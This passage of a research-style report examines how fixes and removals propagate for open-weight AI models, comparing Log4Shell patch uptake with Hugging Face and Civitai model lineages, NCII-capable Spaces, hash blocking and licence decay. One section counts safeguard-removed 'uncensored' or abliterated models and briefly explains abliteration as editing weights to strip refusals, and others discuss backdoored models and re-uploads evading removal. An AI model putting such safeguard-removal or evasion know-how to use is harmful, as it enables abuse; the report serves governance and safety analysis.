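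These are shares of requests, not people. The researchers deliberately did not record who made each request, and a visitor who got an error might well have reworded the request and tried again. They checked only a sample of the classifier's judgements by hand and could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Their claim that 73% is a lower bound also seems too strong for one week of data from a few unfamiliar Spaces. But even if the true share were half as large, that would still be hundreds of requests a week, which is a lot for Spaces that nobody had advertised.

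Hugging Face has far more control over Spaces than over downloaded files. A Space runs on Hugging Face's servers, so when the company shuts one down, every user loses it at once, much as ChatGPT's users lost the flattering version of GPT-4o. But it is difficult to find the Spaces that should be shut down among 1.5 million.

One answer is to test Hugging Face Spaces automatically. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that identifies Spaces able to undress people in images. It checks whether the output is sexual and whether the face still matches the one in the input. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use the same software framework, which generally lets a program send them requests. The test misses some abuse, such as sexualised pictures of people who remain clothed, and it needs an arbitrary threshold for when two faces match.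 Still, it found several offending Spaces in August 2026, and Hugging Face could presumably run it on a much larger scale than a small nonprofit can.

### What a platform can do about a file

Model files are harder to control. The simplest measure is for platforms to delete them, as they have also done with models altered for cyberattacks. Deleting an image model removes its sample pictures as well as the file, but existing copies remain.

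A platform can also require users to log in, identify themselves or accept conditions before they download a model. This deters some casual users. It also gives the publisher a list of recipients, which would help it notify them if a fault were found later. But the leak of LLaMA showed that a single recipient can put a restricted model on the open internet.

Sometimes a platform stops running a model but still lets people download it. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. In response, Civitai removed the company's core models and 563 derivatives from its online generator but still offered the derivatives for download, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). This stopped people who depended on Civitai's computers, but not those who had a suitable computer of their own.

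To keep a deleted model from coming back, a platform can block its hash. Civitai identifies files by their SHA-256 hashes. Two different files practically never share one, so a platform can safely act on a match without human review. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and the archivists' website used the same hashes to find the re-uploads. Hugging Face could have compared the list with its own files and found thousands of the re-uploads, whatever their names. With 5,000 models under meaningless names, this would have been far quicker than waiting for complaints.

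But even a slight change to a file defeats the block. Besides the weights, a model file usually contains a header with notes about the model's training. If someone edits a note, the hash changes, though the model still produces the same pictures. Compressing the weights or saving them in another format also changes the hash. Many people do these things for ordinary reasons, so the block can miss a copy even if nobody is trying to evade it.

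A platform could hash only the weights and not the header, which would catch a file with edited notes but not a compressed one. PhotoDNA avoids the equivalent problem for pictures by comparing what they look like. Comparing models' weights directly can still find a match after many alterations that defeat a hash. Neither hashing nor comparing weights will necessarily recognise a new adapter trained from scratch on the same photographs.

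So platforms also need a way to judge new uploads. Civitai had some success with this even before its ban. Hawkins and colleagues cite Civitai's own report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and was removing another five to ten models a month. They found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors, but they did not look in private communities, where people are more likely to share them.

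Adapters of adults who aren't famous are harder for a platform to recognise, because it has nothing to compare them with. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking for evidence of consent, which puts the burden on uploaders, who know whose photographs they used. They also suggest banning persistent offenders. One account had uploaded 975 of the 34,439 celebrity models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one, so removing most of the supply would require banning many people.

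Models suspected of generating child abuse images are even harder to check, because a moderator should not generate illegal pictures to find out what a model does. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting the weights and the model's internal processing without producing an image. The combined method has not yet been tested in controlled experiments.

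### Does removal keep casual users away?

Bengio and colleagues see removal as a barrier to casual users. This is plausible here too, since few casual users would join an archivists' Discord server or look for a file under a false name. The events at Civitai support this view to some extent, because most of the deleted models were not among the re-uploads that 404 Media found, and active users complained about the loss.

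The Spaces are the strongest evidence against it. A year after Civitai's ban, someone with no technical skill could search Hugging Face for a tool to undress a person in a photograph. This takes less effort than using an adapter did, and it puts different people at risk. Civitai's adapters mostly depicted women with some public profile, but only 3.6% of the requests that AI Forensics recorded involved a recognisable person. Removing every celebrity adapter would not protect a student from a classmate who uses one of these tools on a photograph of her.

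Removing the adapters is still worthwhile, because the women they depict benefit if fewer people download them. Hugging Face could measure how much they benefit. Before the ban, Civitai's celebrity models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month over the 26 months that Hawkins and colleagues studied. Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for the re-uploads, but Hugging Face displays monthly downloads for each repository, so someone with the list of hashes could add them up. If the total were 57,000, for example, public downloads on the two sites would have fallen by about 90%.

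## Log4Shell: how far a software patch travels

In December 2021, system administrators wanted to remove a faulty file from their machines and often could not find it. The file belonged to Log4j, a free library (a package of ready-made code) that Java programs use to record what they are doing. A feature that volunteers added in 2013 made Log4j follow certain instructions in the text it recorded, including instructions to fetch code from another computer. Anyone who could get a program to record a line of text, for example by typing it into a login form, could therefore run their own code on the machine.

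The flaw became known as Log4Shell. The spread of its fix gives a rough upper limit for what an update can achieve once the developer no longer controls the copies, because nearly everyone who had the faulty code wanted the fix, it was free, and governments urged people to install it.

### Sixteen days from report to patch

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Log4j's volunteers began reviewing a fix in public on 29 November and had a test version by 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack on WeChat, and Twitter users soon reported real attacks. Apache brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of the US government's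 Cyber Safety Review Board, records these events day by day.

On the same day, Apache published the flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), which listed the affected versions, 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1, and the version to install.

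As with Gemma's chat template, the first fix was incomplete. Version 2.15.0 still let attackers in under certain configurations, according to the Apache Software Foundation's list of Log4j flaws. Three more releases followed by 28 December, and administrators who had worked through the first weekend had to update their machines again.

### Packages inside packages

Apache could not contact Log4j's users because it did not know who they were. It knew that many projects and products included the library, but the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* says any further numbers would be speculation and "most likely wrong by a wide margin".

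On 16 December, Google (2021) found that 35,863 packages on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, had at least one version that depended on the affected code. That was more than 8% of the store. The average security advisory affected 2%, and the median was below 0.1%. The count included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion library that the advisory had listed at first. Once the advisory made clear that only log4j-core had the flaw, Google reduced its figure to just over 17,000 packages, about 4%. Neither count shows how many companies or machines ran the packages.

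Only about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages used Log4j directly. The other 80% had it because they used some other package that contained it, often at several removes. Google found the majority of affected packages had Log4j five levels down, and a few had it nine levels down. (Google published this breakdown only for the larger count, so the proportions for log4j-core alone may differ.)

Fixes take longer to reach programs that depend on Log4j through several other packages, because each maintainer normally waits for the package below to be updated. Suppose a web shop's program uses a payment package, which uses a reporting package, and so on down to Log4j at the fifth level. The maintainer of the package that uses Log4j directly has to release a version with the new Log4j, then the next maintainer has to adopt that version, and so on up to the shop. If each of the five updates had an 80% chance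 of ever happening, the fix would reach the shop 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Java's conventions added to the delay. Java programmers usually name one exact version of each package they use, so a program doesn't get a new release until somebody edits that number. In npm, the equivalent store for JavaScript, programmers commonly accept any version within a range, and the next build automatically picks up the newest release in that range. Google noted that these automatic updates can also bring new problems.

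A programmer who knew that a program depended on Log4j indirectly could fix it without waiting for the libraries in between to update. Java's build tools use the first version they find as they work down through a program's dependencies, so the programmer could list the repaired Log4j in the program itself and override the older versions below. The hard part was finding out that the program contained Log4j.

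In less than a week, maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages, or 13% of the first count. Google's note of 19 December put the share at 25%, but most of the rise probably comes from using a smaller total of 17,000, a quarter of which is about 4,250 packages. Google also checked earlier critical flaws on Maven Central and found that maintainers had fixed only 48% of the affected packages. It expected the full repair to take years.

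### Vulnerable downloads four years later

In July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board similarly called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected faulty copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. One US cabinet department had already spent 33,000 working hours on the problem. The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it said many organisations did not collect the information that would have revealed one.

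The latest figures are from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central. Its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* reports that developers downloaded vulnerable versions of Log4j more than 42 million times in 2025, which was 13% of all Log4j downloads. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that the share ranged from 8% to 29% across the ten countries with the most developers. India had the highest share, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

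The 13% figure measures downloads, and the share of machines running Log4j that are vulnerable could be higher or lower. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and three cloud companies account for 86% of all Maven Central traffic. A modest number of neglected build scripts could produce millions of downloads, while a server that nobody has touched since 2020 produces none.

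Still, 87% is good by the standards of ordinary software. The makers of jdom2, a Java library for handling XML files, released a security fix in the same month as Log4j's, but few people outside the software industry heard of it. Sonatype found that about 58% of jdom2 downloads in 2025 were still vulnerable versions. Sonatype sells tools for managing such packages and has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem, but it also has the store's own download logs. The comparison suggests that far fewer users adopt a fix when there are no headlines or government orders, and most fixes to open-weight models will have neither.

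### The tools behind the 87%, and whether models have them

Security teams responding to Log4Shell could rely on shared records that the software industry had built over two decades. Weaker versions of some of these records now exist for AI models.

The CVE number is the simplest. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that numbers each software flaw so that vendors and users can be sure they mean the same one. Programs that load and run AI models get CVE numbers like any other software. No comparable practice seems to have taken hold by 2026 for faults in the weights themselves. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, numbers failures of AI systems, but companies' security scanners do not routinely check their models against it. When Google repaired Gemma 4 in July, it did not give the new files a new version number.

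A CVE record also states which versions have the flaw. Apache's list gives the ranges for one of the later Log4j flaws as 2.0-beta9 up to 2.3.1, 2.4 up to 2.12.3, and 2.13.0 up to 2.17.0. The last number in each range is the repaired version, and there are three because some users were stuck on older editions of Java. If the record is right, a scanner can use these ranges to check in seconds whether a machine has a vulnerable version. Sonatype found 20,362 cases in which public records marked a harmless package as vulnerable, and 167,286 in which they missed a vulnerable one.

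A model developer could publish a similar list of affected revisions, but it would be conclusive only for exact copies. Every Java program that includes Log4j 2.14.1 contains the same faulty code, whereas somebody has to test a fine-tune to find out whether it still has the fault.

To use such a list, a company also has to know what software it is running. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so in theory it would have told administrators at once where Log4j was. But the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept bills of materials, and none reported using one to find Log4j. The bills of materials described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers, and were hard for other programs to read.

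The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and training data in 2023 and 2024. A company can use them to record that its customer service system runs a certain revision of Gemma 4, then check that record if Google announces a serious fault. But the entry for a model's parent is only as reliable as what the uploader declared, and many uploaders declare nothing. Nobody seems to have published a case in which an AI bill of materials helped to trace a faulty model.

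Automatic updating has a closer counterpart in programs that load the "main" version of a model from Hugging Face. They get the latest weights, much as an npm package with an open version range gets the latest release that the range allows. After a fix, an adapter loaded with that model also runs on the corrected weights, even if its maker never tested it on them.

A Java maintainer can pass on a repaired Log4j in minutes by changing a version number and rebuilding the package. There is no similar shortcut for fine-tunes and merges, which somebody has to remake. During the Log4j emergency, some administrators removed the dangerous feature without waiting for a new version by deleting one small file, JndiLookup.class. Model weights have no equivalent file to delete, since the numbers that produce an unwanted behaviour usually serve other purposes too.

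Some software stores also let publishers discourage the use of an old version without breaking the programs that depend on it. On PyPI, the store for Python packages, and crates.io, the store for Rust packages, a publisher can "yank" a release. Installers then stop choosing it for new projects, but a project that already asks for exactly that version can still get it. PyPI also lets the publisher give a reason, which the installer shows to anyone who downloads the yanked version. Maven Central has no yanking and, as a rule, does not let publishers change or delete a release, so Log4j 2.14.1 was still available to download in 2025.

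Hugging Face does not appear to offer anything like a yank. A publisher can link an old model to its successor or delete the repository, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A yanked entry would keep the original files, their hashes and a warning in one place. That would be an improvement for a model with a bug or a backdoor, but unsuitable for one that makes images of child abuse, because anyone could still download the file using its exact identifier.

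### Who gains from installing the fix

Companies that ran Log4j in December 2021 were themselves the targets of attacks. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. Administrators gave up their weekends to install the patch because it protected their own companies' machines.

A break-in could harm customers as well as the system's owner by exposing their data, so governments added some pressure. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks, and the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps. The review board heard anecdotal reports that the FTC's warning prompted a good deal of work. Both measures applied to identifiable organisations that already had reason to deal with the flaw.

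A business whose product contains a backdoored open-weight model is in much the same position, and better version numbers and bills of materials would help it act sooner.

Someone who uses an image model to make fake nudes of classmates gains nothing from a version that refuses. The tools that spread the Log4j patch don't change this. He can turn off automatic updates and has no reason to keep a bill of materials. A regulator can't give him two weeks to comply without knowing who he is. The 87% figure therefore doesn't apply to fixes for harmful abilities, however good the records become.

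An update may still affect people who have no strong preference between versions. Sonatype says developers keep using old Java packages mostly out of habit. They pick a version once, copy it from project to project and never look at it again. Model users presumably behave the same way, and many will take whatever file a platform offers first. If that file is the corrected one, some people who might have misused the old model on a whim will never have it. The number of such people is unknown, and it is discouraging that many users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

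### The cost of announcing a hazard

CISA's alert gave defenders and attackers the same list of vulnerable versions. Security engineers have long accepted this because attackers can learn nearly as much from the patch itself, by comparing the code before and after the repair to find the flaw. In May 2022, CISA warned that attackers had worked out flaws in VMware's software within 48 hours of the release of updates that fixed them.

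Something similar may have happened with Log4j. The company that posted the screenshot on WeChat had analysed Apache's test version of 6 December. The review board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected with it, found the flaw there, but the board could not confirm this. Less than two hours after the public disclosure, one technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable machines.

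People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret from the public until a patch is ready. Anthropic does this for flaws that its AI models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). It tells the maintainers privately and at first publishes only a hash of each report, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic did not alter the report. It publishes the details after a set period. The method works because attackers can exploit a flaw like Log4Shell only on systems that haven't been patched, so the details become less useful to them as more people install the patch.

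Someone who wants to use a model's harmful ability needs only the old file, which he may already have, whereas someone exploiting a software flaw needs a victim who hasn't updated. Suppose a developer announces that version 1.1 of a model no longer gives useful help with making a nerve agent, and that everyone should replace version 1.0. Anyone who wants that help learns that version 1.0 gives it, which they may not have suspected, and that they have a reason to download it before it disappears. Other people's updates don't affect their copy, so the information is as useful five years later as on the first day, and no waiting period makes it safe to publish.

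There is some evidence that announcements attract this kind of interest. Interest in WizardLM-2 surged after its withdrawal, and Civitai's archivists organised a rescue when they saw tighter rules coming.

Saying nothing can also do harm, because holders who would install a fix can't do so if they haven't heard of it. Whether silence or public notice does more harm depends on the fault. For a backdoor, a developer can name the affected versions and keep the trigger secret. A prompt public notice is clearly right in this case, because holders learn what to replace and outsiders learn only that a backdoor exists. If the fault is that the model helps with weapons, few holders would be safer for knowing, and the notice would mainly inform people who might misuse it. A developer might do better to include the change in a general update with a plain description, and to write privately to the companies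 that serve the model to large numbers of users.

A determined person can soon work out what a quiet update like this changed. Anyone with both versions can ask them the same thousand questions and look for answers that differ, just as attackers compare two versions of a program. But this takes more effort than reading an advisory, and the person needs some idea of what to ask.

### Flaws reported faster than people fix them

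Log4j had a patch within 16 days of the first report. Many flaws now wait much longer, because AI models find them faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to search important software for flaws with its strongest models. On 2 November, the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

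The real share is probably higher. Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date lists 629 released patches among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, while only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. He also notes that the critical analysis behind the lower figure came from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

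Many of the reports were also recent, so some maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some reports also do not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

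Even so, 12% is low, and most of the delay comes from human work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to volunteers who are often already short of time.

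AI can also write patches, but the results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Stronger models have come out since those tests and may help clear some of this backlog. A partial patch is especially dangerous for people who rely on version numbers, because a scanner will mark the new version as safe.

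The 87% figure for Log4j thus describes a flaw that had a good patch. Before any holder can install a fix, someone has to confirm the fault, repair it and test the result. Repairing a model may require new training and another round of safety tests. Holders of WizardLM-2 who wanted a tested version never had one to install.

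## Hugging Face: how derivatives spread and what their records show

Google could count the packages that depended on the faulty Log4j within a week, because every package on Maven Central lists the packages it needs. Hugging Face has a looser record of which models people made from which, and several research groups have used it since 2025 to map the family trees of open-weight models. A developer with a fix can use these maps to estimate where a fault may have spread and how many of the affected derivatives anyone could find.

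Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records from Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 models there on 28 February for *Learning From the Best*. If both counts are complete, the site gained about 4,500 models a day between those dates.

### The shape of the family trees

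*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models to connect each derivative to its parent, the model that its uploader named as its source. One of its family trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, come directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descend from two of those five fine-tunes. If IBM found a fault, the makers of these two fine-tunes would be the most useful people to contact.

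Many other trees are flatter, with most derivatives made directly from one popular base, while some chains run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent. Of these, 40,922 were at least two steps down a recorded chain of fine-tunes, including 10,965 that were at least three steps down. So about 79% were one step down, 16% were two and 6% were three or more.

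The network that Wei and colleagues built is newer and also includes the other kinds of derivative:

| Kind of model | Number in the network, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Quantizations | 124,908 |
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

These figures add up to more than the 685,139 models in the network, so some models must count under two headings.

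Which family is largest depends on how one counts. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, from the Flux line of image generators that people also used for most of the deepfake adapters described earlier. Wei and colleagues instead grouped models connected by any chain of links. The largest group has 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, and includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. None of these three derives from another. They are in the same group because some models have parents in more than one family, which links those families. Faults pass only from parent to derivative, so a fault in BERT could not spread through the whole group.

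Wei and colleagues also measured whether people who make derivatives move on to newer models. They took 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives, and looked at what people built in the 90 days after each one appeared. Their index is

$$\frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

where X is the number of new models made from the newer model only, Z the number made from its parent only, and Y the number made from both. If three people build on the newer model and 30 on its parent, the index is (3 − 30)/33, or about −0.82. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. People mostly went on building on the parent.

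This suggests that if a developer publishes a corrected model next to the faulty one, others may keep fine-tuning the old version for months. But it probably overstates the problem, because most of the 29,286 were not meant to replace their parent models, and a correction announced by the original developer should do better than a stranger's fine-tune.

### The derivatives that people download

Counting models in a family tree gives the same weight to a model with ten downloads as to one with ten million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Hugging Face's internal logs of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

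Because uploaders often leave out how they made a model, trained annotators researched 2,875 of the most popular models by hand, which together had about half of all downloads. Within this sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answers), 16% to models made by continued pretraining (more training of the general kind that produced the base model) and 4% to quantizations. Models two or more steps from their base had 7%. A developer who could reach the direct derivatives would therefore reach most of the derivative downloads in this sample, though less popular models may well be more steps from their base.

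The 4% for quantizations is a five-year average. Their share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% by 2025. Much of this traffic goes to a few accounts that convert other people's models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of recent downloads. lmstudio-community is clearly the most downloaded of these converters. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, it had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen, whose companies train their own models. Nobody seems to have published a site-wide count of quantizations by account.

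When people who have copies of a model want a fix, the developer should first contact the accounts that publish converted versions. The repaired Gemma 4 template reached one redistributor's compressed copies within three days, and three or four such accounts can make a corrected file available to a large share of users.

The same ranking shows that people kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway deleted it. Among models created that year, "stable-diffusion-v1-5" was the second most downloaded, with 2.4% of downloads, and a copy named "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had another 1.1%. The model dates from October 2022, so these are evidently re-uploads, which Hugging Face lists as new models with new creation dates. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which led the ranking with 2.8%.

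### Safeguard-removed models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) counts language models that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. The study searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "abliterated" (abliteration edits the weights to remove refusals). By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories on 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

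The count could be too high or too low. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also appear on models that nobody altered for this purpose. The search also misses models whose uploaders avoided such words, as Civitai's archivists did when they named their files "Test model". Because the count is of repositories, it can include the same altered model several times in different compressed forms. More than half of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers.

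Derivatives of Meta's Llama models accounted for 4,386 repositories, about half of the total. But Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of repositories created before 1 March 2025 to 32.1% of those created after, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. People who remove safeguards evidently move to new base models much faster than users of old Java packages move to new versions. The count ended before the release of GLM-5.3, which also had altered copies in 2026.

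The five most downloaded accounts supplied 60.6% of these downloads, and one account, mradermacher, hosted 1,593 of the repositories (18.5%). If Hugging Face removed those five accounts, public downloads would fall sharply, at least at first. But the five mostly convert and host models, which others could do, and more than 1,200 other accounts were already hosting such models.

### A field that uploaders can leave empty

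All these family trees depend on what uploaders wrote. Someone who publishes a derivative on Hugging Face can name its parent in a field called "base_model", and the site turns the entry into a tag that links the two pages. The field is optional, and nobody verifies the entry. An uploader can forget to fill it in, name the wrong model, or hide the parent on purpose.

Even when the entry is correct, the tag contains the parent's account and name but not the revision. A fine-tune of Gemma 4 31B therefore has the same tag whether its maker started from the files before or after Google's July 2026 repair. The fine-tune's creation date would not establish which version the maker used, since the maker may have worked from an old download.

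Wei and colleagues looked for each model's parent first in its tags and then elsewhere, including the configuration file that accompanies an adapter. They found a valid parent for 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models and none for the other 71%.

Fewer than 71% of models are derivatives with a missing parent record, because the models that declare no parent include originals, such as BERT or a student's first exercise. Many repositories also hold no working model. Wu and colleagues discarded half of the repositories older than six months because they had less than 300 megabytes of model files. That often meant the weights were missing, though many adapters are also that small.

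In October 2025, Xu, Ye and colleagues extracted 1,033,781 links between models and their parents from 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories (*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, 2026). Even if every link belonged to a different model, about 52% of the repositories would have no known parent. The true share is higher because a merged model has several links. It is unknown how many of these repositories hold undeclared derivatives, although comparing weights can expose some.

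*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation empty. The paper's tool, SemFin, tries to fill in missing entries automatically using the model's configuration file, a short text file with the settings that software needs to build the model before loading its weights, such as the number of layers. These settings change in regular ways when people alter a model. For example, quantized copies gain settings for the compression, and many derivatives lose general settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

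The group trained classifiers on the names of these settings and the tags from 317,133 language models. After the classifiers filled in the missing methods, the number of chains with a known method at every step about quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The abstract gives the increase as 75.9%, but that is the share of the final chains that are new. The group's starting list may have been cut short, because its 1,048,575 models are exactly as many as fit in an Excel sheet below the header row.

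SemFin would help an investigator decide how to test a derivative, since a quantization and a fine-tune need different checks. It does not name a missing parent, which is what somebody tracing a fault needs most. A simpler program might sometimes find the parent by reading the model's configuration file. The SemFin paper reproduces this file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, and the first line names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, presumably the model that the chatbot's maker started from. SemFin ignores this because it uses only the names of settings, not their values. It can also predict a model's licence from those of similar models, but a prediction does not give anyone permission to use the model.

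### Names and files that don't match

Without a link to the original model, an investigator can search by name, but a model's name is less precise than a Log4j version number. A name such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the generation, size and type of training, and a redistributor may add "GGUF" at the end. None of these parts identifies which revision of Alibaba's files the redistributor converted.

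People don't use the parts of model names consistently either. Wei and colleagues tried to read the size of 29,286 models from their names and succeeded for 18,707, or 64%. Ajibode and colleagues needed 17 different markers to recognise quantizations, including "4bit", "int4", "q4" and "awq". They also had to check 44 model cards to confirm that "compressed" meant quantized, because "compression" in other names meant shortening the model's input.

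Some developers also keep their training code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, and have to copy changes from one to the other. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the histories of 904 models from 325 such projects in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face 15.82 days later on average. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of projects, activity on the two sites hardly overlapped, and often one site had no activity while work continued on the other.

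For example, the developer of an Indonesian version of BERT created its Hugging Face page in June 2020 and did not update it until 22 September. The project's GitHub repository received many changes in July and August, including corrections to model names and a change of base model in the code, but only a few of them later reached Hugging Face. Anyone who relied on the Hugging Face page had old information and no sign that it was out of date.

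The average of 15.82 days is a rough guide at best. Ajibode and colleagues compared when changes happened on each site, not whether a particular correction made on one reached the other, and many changes to training code do not affect existing weights. Still, some fixes made on one site never reached the other, so a developer's official page can be one of the unrepaired copies.

### How far a notice would travel

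Suppose that a developer finds a backdoor in a base model, and that Hugging Face sends a notice to the maker of every derivative it can trace through declared links. If each link has probability p of being declared, the notice reaches a model d steps below the base with probability

$$R(d) = p^d$$

A model three steps down gets the notice only if all three uploaders named their parent. The table gives the results for two invented values of p, 0.9 for a conscientious community and 0.5 for a careless one.

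| Steps below the base model | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that uploaders decide independently, that p is the same at every depth, that every declared link is correct and that each derivative has one parent. Real trees are less regular. In the Granite tree, 128 derivatives depend on the records of two fine-tunes. Even with p at 0.9, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two has no link to IBM's model, in which case the notice would miss the whole branch below it. A merge of two affected models can make the notice more likely to arrive, because it can come through either parent.

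Most derivatives are not very deep, so depth is a smaller problem than it looks from the table. With the depths that Laufer and colleagues found for fine-tunes (treating everything beyond three steps as three), the notice would reach 88% of them at p = 0.9 and 44% at p = 0.5, only slightly below the 90% and 50% for direct derivatives. The true depths are somewhat greater, because undeclared links make chains look shorter. Even so, a platform would gain more by getting people to name the parent of a direct derivative than by tracing chains of 40 generations.

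These percentages cover only the makers of derivatives. People who downloaded the derivatives would need a separate notice.

### Licence terms that disappear on the way

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or pornography. Altered copies keep the model's abilities automatically, but the conditions stay visible only if each uploader repeats them. Xu and colleagues measured how often uploaders do this by following the recorded links from 1,916 models with use restrictions to 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

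The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. By the same formula as for the notice, with p at about 0.59, roughly 20% of models would still show a restriction after three steps and about 7% after five. The program that sorted the licences agreed well with human judgement: 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss.

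Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record was good enough to determine which terms applied to a model. Their main result is a "governance horizon" seven steps from the base model, where the record was good enough for only 9% of models. But at one step, it was good enough for only 38%. The share then rose above half at some of the next few steps before falling again. Most derivatives are only one or two steps from their base, so the first step deserves more attention than the seventh.

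Uploaders change licences as well as omitting them. Laufer and colleagues found different licences on parent and derivative in 15% of 320,065 links, or about 48,000, and most of the changes were to looser licences. The licence of earlier Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Derivatives that replaced it most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Some of these uploaders may have broken the agreement, though many probably just picked a familiar licence from a list.

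Even fewer licence conditions survive when somebody builds a model into a program. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specifically for AI models were kept in only 4.2% of such cases. A company that buys the program could not then tell from its licence that the original developer had set any limits.

Xu and colleagues compared this with licences on PyPI, where restrictions did not collapse with distance in the same way. The comparison is loose, because they used a different measure for PyPI and the fitted curve matches the data poorly. Their simulation of possible rules for Hugging Face is more useful. A rule that derivatives inherit their parent's terms helped only if the platform enforced it almost everywhere, since many chains start from a model with no stated terms. Requiring every uploader to make a declaration worked with moderate enforcement.

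The same approach could improve the record of parents. If uploaders had to either name a parent or state that they trained the model from scratch, an empty parent field would no longer be ambiguous. People who want to hide a model's origin could still lie, but most people who leave the field blank do so out of carelessness, and they would have to answer.

### Downloads are not people

Automated systems inflate download counts on Hugging Face too. For example, the automated tests for a popular program that runs models repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.36, between a model's downloads and its number of likes.

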